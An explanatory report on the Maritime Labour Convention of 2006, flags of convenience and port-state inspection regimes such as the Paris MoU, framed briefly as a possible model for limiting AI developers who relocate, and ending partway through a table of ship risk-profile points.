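# The Maritime Labour Convention and port-state enforcement against flags of convenience, and whether the method could hold limits on AI

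## Flags of convenience and the origin of the Convention

The *Maritime Labour Convention* (2006) is a treaty that sets minimum working and living conditions for people who work on merchant ships. It comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions write labour standards together. Under the Convention, a government must enforce those conditions on the ships it registers and may also inspect foreign ships in its ports. The power to inspect foreign ships matters because most of the world's merchant capacity sails under the flag of a country other than its owner's. Many of those flags belong to registries that require no real tie between owner and country. Critics call them flags of convenience, while their operators call them "open registries". Governments that want to limit AI would face a related problem, since a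 developer can move to a country without limits. Port inspection is a long-running attempt to address that problem in shipping.

### How a ship gets a nationality

No State has territory on the high seas, so a ship there is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. Every merchant ship must therefore be registered in some country, as the British government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026) explain, and that country is its flag State. A ship visiting a foreign harbour also comes under the authority of that country, the port State, which can refuse it entry or stop it from leaving.

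The *Ever Given*, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, shows how little a ship's flag may have to do with who owns, runs or crews it. The ship flew the flag of Panama, but its owner was a Japanese company, Shoei Kisen Kaisha. A German firm, Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement, ran it from day to day, and all 25 of its crew were Indian. Evergreen of Taiwan had chartered it to carry containers. If one of the seafarers had gone unpaid, the law on board was Panamanian, but the people who could pay him were in Germany or Japan and his own government was in Delhi. None of this was irregular, and a large part of the world fleet is organized similarly.

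A ship's owner is often hard to find, because a single ship commonly belongs to a company that owns nothing else, and that company belongs to another. *Ownership and Control of Ships*, a paper from the early 2000s by the OECD's Maritime Transport Committee, examined how owners who want anonymity can get it, and attributed it more to general company law than to the rules of ship registries.

*Flags of Convenience (FOC)*, a page from the seafarers' union NSU, lists lower taxes, lower crewing costs and less regulatory control as reasons to register a ship abroad. An open registry typically charges a fee based on tonnage and takes little or nothing from the profits. A traditional registry usually requires some of the officers or crew to be nationals, so wages on board follow wages at home, whereas an open registry lets the owner hire qualified seafarers from whichever country has the lowest wages.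 The argument about flags of convenience is mostly about the third reason, lighter regulation.

Flags of convenience are about a century old. American owners moved passenger liners to Panama's register in 1922, partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition, and Liberia opened its register in 1948 with American help. During the twentieth century, many registers loosened the tie they had once required between a ship's owner and its flag, as Robinson (2024) describes in *What's the problem with flags of convenience?*, an article for the maritime union Nautilus.

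In 1970 a British committee of inquiry under Lord Rochdale listed six features of flags of convenience, and lawyers still cite the list. Foreigners may own and control the ships; registration is easy, often through a consulate abroad; taxes are low or absent; the country is small, does not need the ships itself, and gains noticeably from the fees; foreign crews are freely allowed; and the country has neither the power nor the administrative machinery to impose national or international rules on the owners. The large open registries would still accept that the first five features describe them, but they deny the sixth.

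### Who holds the world fleet

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) measures fleets in deadweight tons (dwt), the weight that ships can carry. Its *Maritime and other transport* (2026) lists Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands as the largest registries at the start of 2026, in a world fleet of 2.5 billion dwt. The table compares those figures with the shares a year earlier, from UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), and with the position in September 2026, from allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026). The September figures are in gross tons, which measure a ship's internal volume.

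| Registry | Share of world dwt, January 2025 | Million dwt, January 2026 | Share of world dwt, January 2026 | Million gross tons, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 17.4% | 447 | 17.7% | 317.4 |
| Panama | 15.2% | 350 | about 13.9% | 196.0 |
| Marshall Islands | 12.5% | 318 | about 12.6% | 212.7 |

Liberia's share for 2026 is UNCTAD's figure, reported in the Cyprus Mail's *What the world’s biggest ship registry could mean for Cyprus* (2026). The other two shares are each fleet divided by the same world total. The three countries have few shipowners of their own but together register about 44 per cent of world capacity. The ten largest open registries together hold about 55 per cent, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping research institute ISL.

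In January 2025, 70 per cent of the world's shipping capacity sailed under a flag foreign to its owner, according to UNCTAD. Among the three countries with the largest fleets by ownership, the share was 88 per cent for Greece, 84 per cent for Japan and 61 per cent for China.

Panama's fleet shrank by 15 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, and the Marshall Islands' fleet overtook it. allAfrica gives two reasons. Panama had stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, to distance itself from ships that evade sanctions. Then, after Panama removed a Hong Kong company's operators from two canal ports, Chinese authorities began to scrutinize Panamanian ships more closely, and some Chinese leasing companies made a change of flag a condition of finance. Owners can change flag much faster than they can sell a ship or move a head office, and they do so when a lender or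 a port gives them a reason. A flag State that tightens its rules alone therefore risks losing ships to other flags.

### What the flag State owes, and the "genuine link"

On paper, a flag State has heavy duties. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty on the general law of the oceans, requires every State to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters" over its ships. The State must keep a register, have qualified surveyors check its ships, ensure that officers are properly qualified, and hold an inquiry after serious accidents. Article 94 also expressly requires it to regulate labour conditions, which is why the preamble of the Maritime Labour Convention cites the article.

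Article 91, on the nationality of ships, lets each State set its own conditions for granting its flag but requires a genuine link between the State and the ship. Unions have relied on that requirement ever since.

The treaty does not define the genuine link or attach any consequence to its absence. The omission of a consequence was deliberate. The International Law Commission's 1956 draft of the earlier rule made a genuine link a condition for other States to recognise a ship's nationality, but the Geneva conference of 1958 removed that condition. If a State could refuse to recognise a foreign flag, a ship could be left with no nationality and therefore no State answerable for it. Many delegations thought this worse than a lax registry.

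Later attempts to give the phrase "genuine link" some force failed too. A United Nations convention of 1986 would have required flag States to have a real part in either the ownership or the manning of their ships. It needed 40 States with a quarter of world tonnage to join, and has never entered into force. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea settled the phrase's meaning in the case of the *Saiga*, a tanker that Guinea had seized and that flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The judges held that the purpose of the genuine link is to make flag States carry out their duties better, and that it gives other States no ground for challenging a registration.

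When a flag State neglects its ships, Article 94 lets another State report the facts to it. The flag State must then investigate and, "if appropriate", act, so the remedy depends on the same government that neglected the ships. Anything stronger has to come from the port State, whose authority rests on its own territory and doesn't depend on what the flag State does.

### The unions' case and the registries' reply

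The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), the global body of transport unions, has fought open registries since its Oslo congress of 1948. ITF's *About the FOC Campaign* describes a political campaign and an industrial one. The political campaign aims to abolish the flag-of-convenience system by tying each ship's flag to the nationality or residence of its owners, managers and seafarers. The industrial campaign tries to protect crews under the existing system through collective agreements that set minimum pay and conditions on individual ships.

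ITF's *Flags of Convenience* objects to these flags on three grounds: owners escape their own country's labour law, they use that freedom to impose low wages, long hours and unsafe work, and no national union can reach a crew whose ship has no real nationality. A second ITF source, *Flags of convenience*, counted 43 countries as flags of convenience in 2024 and adds that some of these registries are not run from the country whose flag they sell. This is true of the largest registry, Liberia's, which a company based in the United States administers under the oversight of the Liberia Maritime Authority, according to allAfrica. An estimate puts Liberia's maritime revenue for 2026 at about $30 million, or a little under $5,000 a ship.

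The political half of the campaign has failed, given that 70 per cent of capacity is now under foreign flags. The industrial half has done better because dockworkers' unions in the ITF can refuse to handle a ship, and a network of union inspectors visits ships in port. An ITF factsheet reports 4,074 inspections on ships without an ITF agreement and more than $31.8 million in recovered wages, most of it from those ships. Unions were applying pressure in ports well before governments had a treaty that let them do so systematically.

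The registries answer that the old picture is out of date. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), a trade-press account, presents Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands as round-the-clock regulatory services that compete on compliance and predictable prices. Some evidence supports this. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, grades flag States each year on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and treaty ratification. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries (Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Malta) had no more than one negative mark each, which puts them in the same group as Greece, Japan and China.

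The table calls for some caution because it comes from shipowners, who are the registries' customers, although its port inspection data come from elsewhere. A larger problem is that treaty ratifications and inspection records do not show what a crew earns or whether it can join a union, so the ITF could accept every figure in the table and keep its objection.

Still, the Rochdale committee's sixth feature no longer fits the biggest open registries well. Blueconomy's *La Liberia conquista i mari* (2026), from the Italian trade press, suggests that good standing with the regional bodies that coordinate port inspections is now a selling point, because it spares owners thorough inspections, delays and detentions. On that account, the registries improved because ports made a flag with a poor record expensive for owners. The worst conduct has moved to ships with false registrations and to smaller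 flags, some of which, UNCTAD notes, have grown quickly by registering older tankers that evade sanctions.

### From the 1948 campaign to the 2006 Convention

For decades the ILO wrote maritime labour treaties one subject at a time, with one on ships' cooks, another on crew cabins, and several on hours of work that hardly any States ratified. Each treaty bound only the States that joined it, so a flag State could stay out of all of them.

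Convention No. 147, the Merchant Shipping (Minimum Standards) Convention of 1976, changed the approach in two ways. First, it required a flag State to have laws on safety, social security and working conditions that were "substantially equivalent" to a list of earlier treaties, so a State could accept the substance of many treaties by ratifying one. Second, it allowed a port State to act if it received a complaint about a visiting ship or found evidence that the ship did not meet the Convention's standards. The port State could report to the flag State, with a copy to the ILO, and could take measures to correct conditions clearly hazardous to safety or health, provided it did not delay the ship unreasonably. The power to correct conditions was narrow, since unpaid wages are not in themselves a hazard, but a port State could use it on a foreign ship without the flag State's consent.

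In 1978, several western European maritime authorities agreed in The Hague to use this power together to check living and working conditions on ships. That March, as the agreement was about to take effect, the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. Public anger over the spill made an agreement on labour alone look too narrow. In January 1982, fourteen authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which also covered safety and pollution and took effect that July. Its members agreed to inspect foreign ships to a common standard and share the results, so that a ship could not escape scrutiny by using a port in a neighbouring country.

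By 2001 maritime labour law was spread across dozens of treaties, many of them out of date, and ratification was patchy. In January of that year the shipowners' and seafarers' representatives at the ILO jointly proposed replacing them with a single instrument. Shipowners who already paid for decent food and cabins were losing business to competitors who did not, so they stood to gain from a common minimum standard that ports would enforce.

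Five years of negotiation followed. The ILO's conference adopted the Convention on 23 February 2006 by 314 votes to none, with delegates of governments, employers and workers all voting. It replaced 37 earlier instruments, the oldest from 1920. Liberia, itself a flag of convenience, was the first to ratify, in June 2006. The Convention was to enter into force twelve months after 30 States with a combined third of world gross tonnage had ratified it, and it did so on 20 August 2013.

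### What a seafarer is owed

The Convention covers nearly everyone who works on a commercial ship, publicly or privately owned, but excludes fishing vessels, warships and traditional craft such as dhows. Article IV of the International Labour Organization's text states seafarers' general rights to a safe workplace, fair terms of employment, decent conditions on board, and health care and social protection. Five Titles set out the detailed requirements.

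- Title 1 covers who may work on a ship. The minimum age is 16, or 18 for night work and hazardous work. Seafarers need a medical certificate and training, and governments must regulate the agencies that recruit them.
- Title 2 covers the job: a clear and enforceable contract, wages at least once a month, limits on hours, paid leave, enough crew for the ship, and a free journey home.
- Title 3 sets standards for cabins, recreation, food and drinking water, and requires that the cook have training.
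- Title 4 gives seafarers medical care on board and ashore, in principle without charge. If one of them falls ill or gets hurt because of the job, the shipowner must go on paying wages for at least 16 weeks.
- Title 5 is about enforcement. It divides the work between the flag State, the port State and the countries that supply crews, and includes a duty to treat ships from countries outside the Convention no better than those from countries inside it.

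The Convention defines "shipowner" to include a manager or charterer who has taken over responsibility for running the ship, even when other firms carry out some of the duties. A crew like the *Ever Given*'s therefore has one party to hold to account, wherever the legal owner may be.

Each Title has short Regulations, followed by a Part A that binds governments and a Part B that offers guidance. A government that cannot apply Part A as written may adopt measures that are "substantially equivalent", a phrase carried over from Convention No. 147. This makes the minimum standards somewhat flexible, and the rules on working time show to what extent.

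Every government must set one of two limits. It can cap work at 14 hours in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days, or guarantee at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 hours in any seven days. Both limits allow 14 hours of work in a day, but the rest limit allows more work over a week. A week has 168 hours, so 77 hours of rest leave 91 for work, which is 19 more than the work limit allows.

A seafarer may also split the daily rest into at most two periods, one of them at least six hours long, with no more than 14 hours between them. On a small ship, two officers may relieve each other on the bridge every six hours, so that each works 12 hours a day and 84 a week, and rests for the same number in six-hour blocks. That schedule is lawful if the flag State sets a minimum for rest, but it is 12 hours a week over the limit if the State sets a maximum for work. Even when lawful, the schedule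 has almost no slack. If the captain calls an officer out for an hour in the middle of a rest period to help bring the ship into port, that day's rest is split into three periods and breaks the rule, although it still totals more than ten hours. In an emergency the captain may suspend the schedule and give the rest later, and a collective agreement can allow other exceptions. A port officer has to know which of the two limits the flag State chose before judging the ship's record of hours.

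## Writing a rule that binds ships from countries that stay out

The Convention's standards, including its limits on working time, bind only the flag States that ratify it. An owner who found them expensive could avoid them by registering the ship in a country that had not ratified, and Convention No. 147 had only partly prevented this. The drafters of 2006 tried to close the remaining gap by telling ratifying States how to treat ships from countries that stay out.

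### The duty in Article V(7)

Article V(7) of the ILO's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2006) requires each ratifying State to carry out its responsibilities so that ships from countries that have not ratified the Convention "do not receive more favourable treatment" than ships from countries that have. Lawyers call this the principle of no more favourable treatment. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has contained a version of it since 1973.

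The duty works together with Article V(4), which allows a ratifying State to inspect any foreign ship in its ports for compliance with the Convention. A port State does not have to inspect a given ship, but when its officers inspect one from a non-ratifying country, they must hold it to at least the standard they would apply to a ship from a ratifying country. This obligation falls only on the port State, not on the country that stayed out.

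In practice, port officers treat the two ships differently because of their papers. A ratifying flag State must issue a maritime labour certificate to each ship of 500 gross tons or more that trades internationally, along with a declaration that lists the national rules and the owner's measures for meeting them. Port officers in other ratifying States must accept these documents as evidence of compliance. If the papers are in order, nobody has complained and nothing on board looks wrong, the inspection ends. A non-ratifying State cannot issue a certificate that has this effect, so an officer who boards one of its ships will normally carry out a more detailed inspection of contracts, wage accounts, hours of rest, cabins and food.

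Suppose two bulk carriers reach Rotterdam, one flying Liberia's flag and the other the flag of a country that has not ratified the Convention. If conditions on both are good, the Liberian ship shows its certificate, while the other has to prove the same facts through a longer inspection. The second ship's owner also cannot defend bad conditions by pointing out that the flag State never ratified. An owner who chooses such a flag therefore has to meet the same standard in Rotterdam and loses the quicker check.

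Naftika Chronika's *The role of the MLC in ensuring dignity, fair treatment, and wellbeing* (2026), by an official of the maritime union Nautilus International, concludes that this eliminates any competitive advantage from not ratifying, which slightly overstates the effect. A ship that trades only between non-ratifying countries never meets the rule, and a port State that seldom inspects hardly applies it. A government that stays out also avoids duties that no port officer can check, such as inspecting its own fleet and submitting its maritime labour laws to the ILO's Committee of Experts, which reviews whether ratifying States have met their obligations.

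Article V(7) removes most of what a shipowner gains when a flag state stays out of the convention, but less of what the government gains. That is usually enough to persuade a country with an open registry to join, because the registry's customers are shipowners, who can move their ships to a flag whose certificates ports accept.

### Whether a port State may judge life at sea

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty cannot create obligations for a State that has not consented to it. Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention can look like a way around this rule. Ryngaert and Ringbom (2016) give the usual defence in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on port State powers. A port is part of a State's territory, and foreign ships have no general right to enter it, although particular treaties may promise them entry. A State that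 may refuse entry may also attach conditions to it, and a ship that comes in must obey local law as any foreign visitor must. On this view, a ratifying State is using a power it already had, and the Maritime Labour Convention settles how it will use that power.

Governments used this power over seafarers' wages long before 2006. A 1915 American law let crews, including those on foreign ships, demand half of their earned wages in an American port. In 1916 a British sailor, John Dillon, made that demand on a British ship in Pensacola, although his contract postponed payment until the voyage ended. The United States Supreme Court sided with him in 1920, in *Strathearn Steamship Co. v. Dillon*. It held that Congress could control the payment of foreign crews as a condition of using American ports.

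The objection is that such conditions reach far beyond the port. Suppose a ship from a non-ratifying country docks in Hamburg. A yard in South Korea built its cabins, an agency in Manila drew up its crew's contracts, and its second officer worked too many hours in the middle of the Indian Ocean. If the flag State's law allowed all of this and Germany still applies its conditions, Germany seems to be legislating for a foreign workplace on the high seas, where Article 92 of UNCLOS places a ship under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag State.

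Ryngaert and Ringbom take the objection seriously and separate the power to enforce a rule from the power to make it. Enforcement is territorial, since the officers act only in port. But a State can enforce only rules it has authority to make, so the question is whether Germany may make rules about the crew's cabins, contracts and working hours.

The rule is easy to justify for the cabins, because they are in Hamburg with the ship. The legal scholar Robin Churchill makes this territorial argument for standards on construction, equipment and manning, on the grounds that a ship that fails them may endanger the port. The argument extends fairly naturally to the food store, an expired medical certificate and wages still unpaid on the day of the visit. It is harder to apply to excessive hours worked weeks earlier on the high seas, because that conduct ended before the ship arrived.

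Port States deal with finished conduct of this kind by penalizing something that happens in port. In pollution cases they charge the ship with presenting an inaccurate oil record book, so they don't have to claim authority over the discharge at sea. Flag States have protested surprisingly little. The Convention also requires ships to keep records of seafarers' hours, so a missing or false record gives an officer a similar basis for acting. Ryngaert and Ringbom caution that if a State can bring almost any conduct under its territorial jurisdiction by asking for a document about it, territory does little to limit what States may regulate.

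Another reply concerns the sanction. Ryngaert and Ringbom report Erik Molenaar's argument, which distinguishes punishments such as fines and arrest from the withholding of a benefit to which a foreign ship has no right. Entry to a port is such a benefit, so a State needs less authority to refuse entry than to impose a fine. Ryngaert and Ringbom call this a paradox, because refusal of entry, especially by many States together, usually hurts an owner more than a fine does.

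Molenaar's distinction only partly fits the Convention. An officer who finds serious faults can detain the ship, and stopping a ship from leaving goes further than refusing it entry. But detention ends when the owner corrects the faults or the port State accepts a plan to correct them, so it is more like a condition of using the port than a punishment.

Article 92 is a weaker obstacle than it looks. Arron Honniball, another contributor to the issue, reads it as a rule about enforcement on the high seas, which port States do not attempt. Ryngaert and Ringbom find this reading fairly convincing, but point out that it gives the port State no positive authority and that a flag State can still object that its connection to the ship is stronger. UNCLOS also requires good faith and forbids abuse of rights. International trade law may constrain port States more, because a rule that obstructs trade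 can lead to a case at the World Trade Organization.

The Convention is well placed on these last points because its standards come from a multilateral treaty, a ratifying State must apply them to its own ships, and Article V(7) requires equal treatment without adding a penalty for outsiders. The legal case is strongest for conditions that an officer can see or document in port, and weaker but still respectable for what happened earlier in the voyage.

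### What the drafters conceded

Article V(7) has effect only in the ports of States that ratify, so the drafters needed many ratifications and made joining easier in several ways. They still set a high threshold for entry into force, at 30 States with 33 per cent of world tonnage. The tonnage requirement prevented countries with few ships from starting a regime that most of the industry could ignore. The 30-State requirement was needed because a few large registries could have met the tonnage requirement without adding many of the ports where inspections have to happen.

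The ratifying States passed the tonnage threshold in 2009, according to *Milestone ratifications of seafarers' labour rights charter*, an ILO announcement reprinted by VNNIOSH. They did not number 30 until August 2012, when Russia and the Philippines ratified, and by then they held nearly 60 per cent of world tonnage. The Convention required a further year before it took effect, so seven and a half years passed between adoption and entry into force, during which no port State had a duty to apply it.

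Splitting the detailed rules into a binding Part A and a non-binding Part B was a larger concession. Governments must give Part B "due consideration", and one that follows it can be confident the ILO will regard the matching duty in Part A as met. But port inspectors check only the binding provisions. For example, Part A requires every ship to carry a medicine chest, while the detailed advice on looking after its contents is in Part B.

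The effect is greatest for pay. These duties bind:

- Shipowners must pay seafarers regularly and in full, as their contracts provide, at intervals of no more than a month and in line with any collective agreement that applies.
- Seafarers must receive a monthly account of what the owner owed and paid, including any exchange rate used.
- Shipowners must give them a way to send money home, at a reasonable charge and a fair exchange rate.

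The convention gives only guidance on how much seafarers should be paid. Part B recommends that an able seafarer, an experienced deck hand below officer rank, earn at least the monthly minimum that an ILO commission periodically sets, which was $673 in 2025. It also recommends a normal week of no more than 48 hours, overtime at one and a quarter times the basic rate, and equal pay for work of equal value whatever a seafarer's national origin.

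A seafarer whose contract promises $400 a month, and who receives it every month, therefore has no claim under the binding wage rules unless national law or a collective agreement sets a higher figure. A seafarer who has waited six weeks for the $1,500 promised in the contract does have a claim. If a ship has an ITF agreement, Part A requires payment of the wages in it, and a port officer can check them. The union's industrial campaign can thus create an enforceable wage floor on individual ships, though governments did not agree to one for the whole industry. A convention with a binding world minimum would probably have lost the support of countries whose seafarers compete partly on price.

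"Substantial equivalence" was another concession. Article VI accepts a State's alternative measure if the State "satisfies itself" that the measure serves the general purpose of the provision and gives effect to it. The State that wants the exception therefore decides whether it meets the test. The ILO's experts may criticize the result afterwards, but a port officer will normally find the alternative written into the ship's declaration and inspect the ship on that basis.

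A ship from a non-ratifying State has no such declaration. Its officers cannot point to a national alternative that the Convention recognises, so the port State can judge the ship only by Part A. On this reading, a flag State that stays out gives up some influence over how foreign ports judge its ships.

When they ratify, governments also choose how much social security to promise. Part A names nine branches, such as medical care and old-age benefit, and requires at least three. Certifico's *Ratifications of MLC* (2013), a copy of the ILO's table, shows that Antigua and Barbuda, an open registry, chose the minimum three: medical care, sickness benefit and unemployment benefit. A country owes this duty mainly to its residents, so accepting it costs a registry little if its ships carry foreign crews.

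### Keeping the rules up to date

Older ILO maritime treaties went out of date because changing one meant asking every government to ratify again. The Convention keeps that slow method for its Articles and Regulations. Article XV provides a faster method for the Code (Parts A and B), which treats governments that do not object as having consented.

A government with the support of at least five ratifying governments can propose an amendment, and so can the shipowners' or seafarers' representatives. After a comment period, normally six months, the proposal goes to a special committee in which governments hold half the votes and shipowners and seafarers hold a quarter each. It needs a two-thirds majority there, including at least half the voting power in each group, so either shipowners or seafarers can block it even if every government supports it. The ILO's annual conference must then approve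 it by a two-thirds majority.

Ratifying States normally have two years to object to an amendment. It fails only if more than 40 per cent of them object and the objectors hold at least 40 per cent of the ratifying States' tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends. With 113 ratifying States, at least 46 would have to object to block an amendment. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have roughly enough tonnage to meet the tonnage condition, but they would need 43 more governments to object with them.

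i-law's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006, as Amended* gives the dates for the first three sets of amendments, and PortNews' *Liberia gives ships 30 days to correct maritime labour documents* (2026) the date on which the fourth took effect. The International Labour Organization adopted the fifth on 6 June 2025. It is not yet in force.

| Approved | In force | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 18 January 2017 | Insurance or other security for abandoned crews, and for death and long-term disability |
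| June 2016 | 8 January 2019 | Harassment and bullying; short extensions of certificates |
| June 2018 | 26 December 2020 | Continued wages for seafarers whom pirates hold captive |
| June 2022 | 23 December 2024 | Recruitment, repatriation, internet access, food, safety and medical care |
| June 2025 | Expected late December 2027 | Violence and harassment; fair treatment of seafarers after accidents or alleged crimes |

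Each set of amendments has taken, or should take, about two and a half years from approval to entry into force. A State can refuse an amendment, or say that it will apply it only after accepting it expressly. Article XV then allows States that accepted the amendment to stop recognising that State's certificates on the subject when its ships enter their ports. This extends the logic of Article V(7) to States that have ratified the Convention but opted out of a new rule.

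New rules reach ships later than the table suggests. Liberia lets a ship keep its old certificate and declaration until its first renewal inspection after an amendment takes effect. Certificates can last five years, so a ship that renewed shortly before December 2024 could carry the older documents until late 2029. In 2026 the registry found that some ships had renewed without updating their documents, and PortNews reports that the registry gave their owners 30 days to correct them. National law can be late too. British guidance on the 2022 amendments, *MGN 706 (M) Amendment 1 MLC, 2006*, tells owners to read it with regulations that date from 2026.

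### Why the large open registries joined first

Liberia ratified the Convention in 2006, the Marshall Islands in 2007, the Bahamas in 2008 and Panama in 2009, though critics of flags of convenience might have expected these countries to hold out longest. Seafarers' Rights International's *When does the MLC apply* lists them among the 30 States for which the Convention entered into force in August 2013. The list also includes Antigua and Barbuda, Cyprus, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Norway, Denmark, Canada and Singapore. Greece, Japan, Germany, Britain and China ratified between 2013 and 2015, so the Convention entered into force for them later.

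One explanation is that registries wanted easier port calls for their customers. Ships under the large open flags call all over the world, so they had the most to gain from a certificate that foreign officers would accept. The timing complicates this explanation because the benefit did not begin until 2013. The registries must have expected the Convention to enter into force, and their own tonnage made this much more likely. They may also have wanted time to certify thousands of ships. The sequence of one large registry a year would fit competition among registries that did not want to be the flag without certificates, but four dates are thin evidence.

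A more sceptical explanation is that the Convention required little of the open registries. It sets no binding wage level, leaves taxes and foreign ownership alone, and lets flag States delegate surveys to private recognised organisations. The United Nations convention of 1986, whose rules on ownership and manning directly threatened the open registries' business, failed. This is good evidence that light obligations were necessary. But light obligations do not explain as well why the open registries ratified the Convention before countries such as Germany and Japan, which should have found most of the standards easier to meet.

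The order of ratification may partly reflect how governments work. Some countries, including Canada and Australia, normally change their laws before they ratify a treaty. The Convention covers shipping, employment, health and social security, so several ministries may have to agree. A country with an open registry and few resident seafarers has less domestic law to change.

Shipowners and unions also pressed for the Convention, which they had proposed together. Lloyd's List reports that the ILO consulted the International Chamber of Shipping and the ITF about which older instruments to keep. The Maritime Executive's *ILO, ICS and ITF Celebrate 20th Anniversary of Maritime Labor Convention* (2026) carries a joint statement in which the Chamber and the ITF recommit themselves to the Convention. Shipowners had more influence than unions over open registries because they pay the registries' fees,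 and those who wanted a common minimum standard also wanted a certificate to prove they met it.

The most likely account combines these explanations. Owners expected ports to enforce the rules, which made ratification attractive to registries, and the modest obligations made it easy to accept. If the registries had joined only because the Convention was weak, they would have had no particular reason to hurry.

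### Who remains outside

The latest count, from the ITF in September 2026, is 113 ratifications by ILO member States, covering 96.6 per cent of world gross tonnage. Beatriz Vacotto, who heads the ILO's maritime unit, gave 112 earlier in the year (Vacotto, in *Twenty years of the MLC, 2006*), and other accounts give 110 or 111. The variation makes little difference to coverage, which was already above 96 per cent when Oman became the hundredth State to ratify in 2022 (Global Issues, *Oman now 100th country to ratify Maritime Labour Convention*, 2022).

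Recent ratifications have therefore added little tonnage, but they can add ports and bring in countries that supply crews. Pakistan, for instance, ratified in 2025, according to Dawn's *Pakistan ratifies 3 international labour standards* (2025). A State that ratifies accepts inspection of its ships in foreign ports under Article V(4), so the legal dispute about binding States without their consent now concerns only flags with about 3.4 per cent of world tonnage.

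The United States is the most important State outside the convention. Naftika Chronika reports that many Gulf States have not ratified it either, although Oman has. Only ILO members can join, which excludes North Korea.

The United States has ratified few ILO conventions, and its governments have generally ratified one only when American law already complied. Its merchant fleet in international trade is small, so its absence removes little tonnage from the Convention, but it does remove many ports. A powerful State that tried to defeat the regime would be a more serious problem than one that stayed out.

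The United States offers some evidence that Article V(7) works, because it had declined to accept the Convention's rules but still helped its shipowners meet them abroad. In 2013, as the Convention was about to enter into force, the US Coast Guard began inspecting American ships against it at their owners' request and issuing statements of voluntary compliance. These statements do not have the legal effect of a maritime labour certificate, but owners can show them to foreign officers.

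The Coast Guard does not enforce the 2006 Convention on foreign ships in American ports, but the United States ratified Convention No. 147 in 1988 and can use the narrower power in it. If a ship arrives in Houston with no drinkable water, Coast Guard officers can require the owner to correct this clear hazard to health before the ship leaves. If the crew has gone six weeks without pay, Convention No. 147 lets the officers only report the matter to the flag State and the ILO, though the crew can still go to an American court under the rule that John Dillon used. In Rotterdam the same crew could complain to a port officer, who could treat the unpaid wages as a breach of the 2006 Convention whether or not the ship's flag State had ratified it.

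## Choosing which ships to inspect

The Convention lets a port State inspect any foreign ship in its harbours, but no port State has enough officers to board them all. Inspectors are scarce partly because of the qualifications required by the Paris MoU, which covers Canada and most of coastal Europe. An inspector needs either experience as a ship's officer, years of work as an engineer, or a relevant degree, followed by at least a year of inspecting ships for a flag State or alongside experienced port officers. In 2025 the members carried out 16,474 inspections on about 14,500 ships, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025*. That is about 45 inspections a day across the whole region, so a ship's chance of being inspected depends heavily on how the authorities choose ships.

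### How ports share the work

A container ship may call at Le Havre, Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg within ten days. If the four ports kept separate records, the crew might go through four inspections in that time, or none because each port left the job to the next. A strict port might also lose traffic to a lenient neighbour. The founding members had this risk in mind. The preamble in the Centre for International Law's consolidated text of the agreement, *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports.

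Each member used to aim to inspect a quarter of the individual ships that called at its own ports. *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a circular from the UK P&I Club, a shipowners' mutual insurer, describes how a joint commitment to inspect every ship that visits the region replaced this target. Officers inspect each ship at intervals that depend on its risk, not at every visit, and an inspection in any member's port counts for all of them.

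The members divide the work under a "fair share" system. They estimate how many inspections the region needs in a year from the average of the previous three years. Each country's share is the number of individual ships that call there, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. Suppose the sum is 60,000 and the region needs 16,000 inspections. A country that 3,000 ships visit has a 5 per cent share and must carry out 800 inspections.

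A member must also inspect every ship whose inspection is overdue, but under the 2019 text it may miss 5 per cent of overdue high-risk ships and 10 per cent of the others. The limit rises to 30 per cent if more overdue ships arrive than its share requires it to inspect. It may also postpone an inspection for up to 15 days if another member's port agrees to do it.

This system depends on a shared database called THETIS, run by the European Maritime Safety Agency, an EU body. It holds ships' particulars, port calls and inspection reports, and shows each national authority which ships are due for inspection, according to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*. It also shows daily whether a country is ahead of or behind its inspection quota. Port authorities have to report when ships actually arrive and leave. In Britain they should do so within 72 hours, according to the Maritime and Coastguard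 Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025). These reports let other members see when a country has let an overdue ship leave without an inspection.

The Paris MoU has 27 active members, not counting Russia, which it suspended in May 2022. To join, a country must have ratified the relevant treaties, and its flag's detention rate must not have exceeded the average in any of the previous three years. Malta and Cyprus, both open registries, are members, so their officers inspect other countries' ships, and other members inspect Maltese and Cypriot ships. Eight similar agreements cover Asia and the Pacific, Latin America, the Caribbean, West and Central Africa, the Black Sea, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean and the Gulf. The US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

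### The ship risk profile

THETIS recalculates a risk profile for every ship each night. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* gives the points that count against a ship.

| Input | What earns points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| Age | More than 12 years | 1 |
| Flag | On the black list as medium risk | 1 |
| Flag | On the black list in any worse category | 2 |
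| Recognised organisation | Low or very low performance | 1 |
| Company | Low or very low performance | 2 |
| The ship's own record | Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 |

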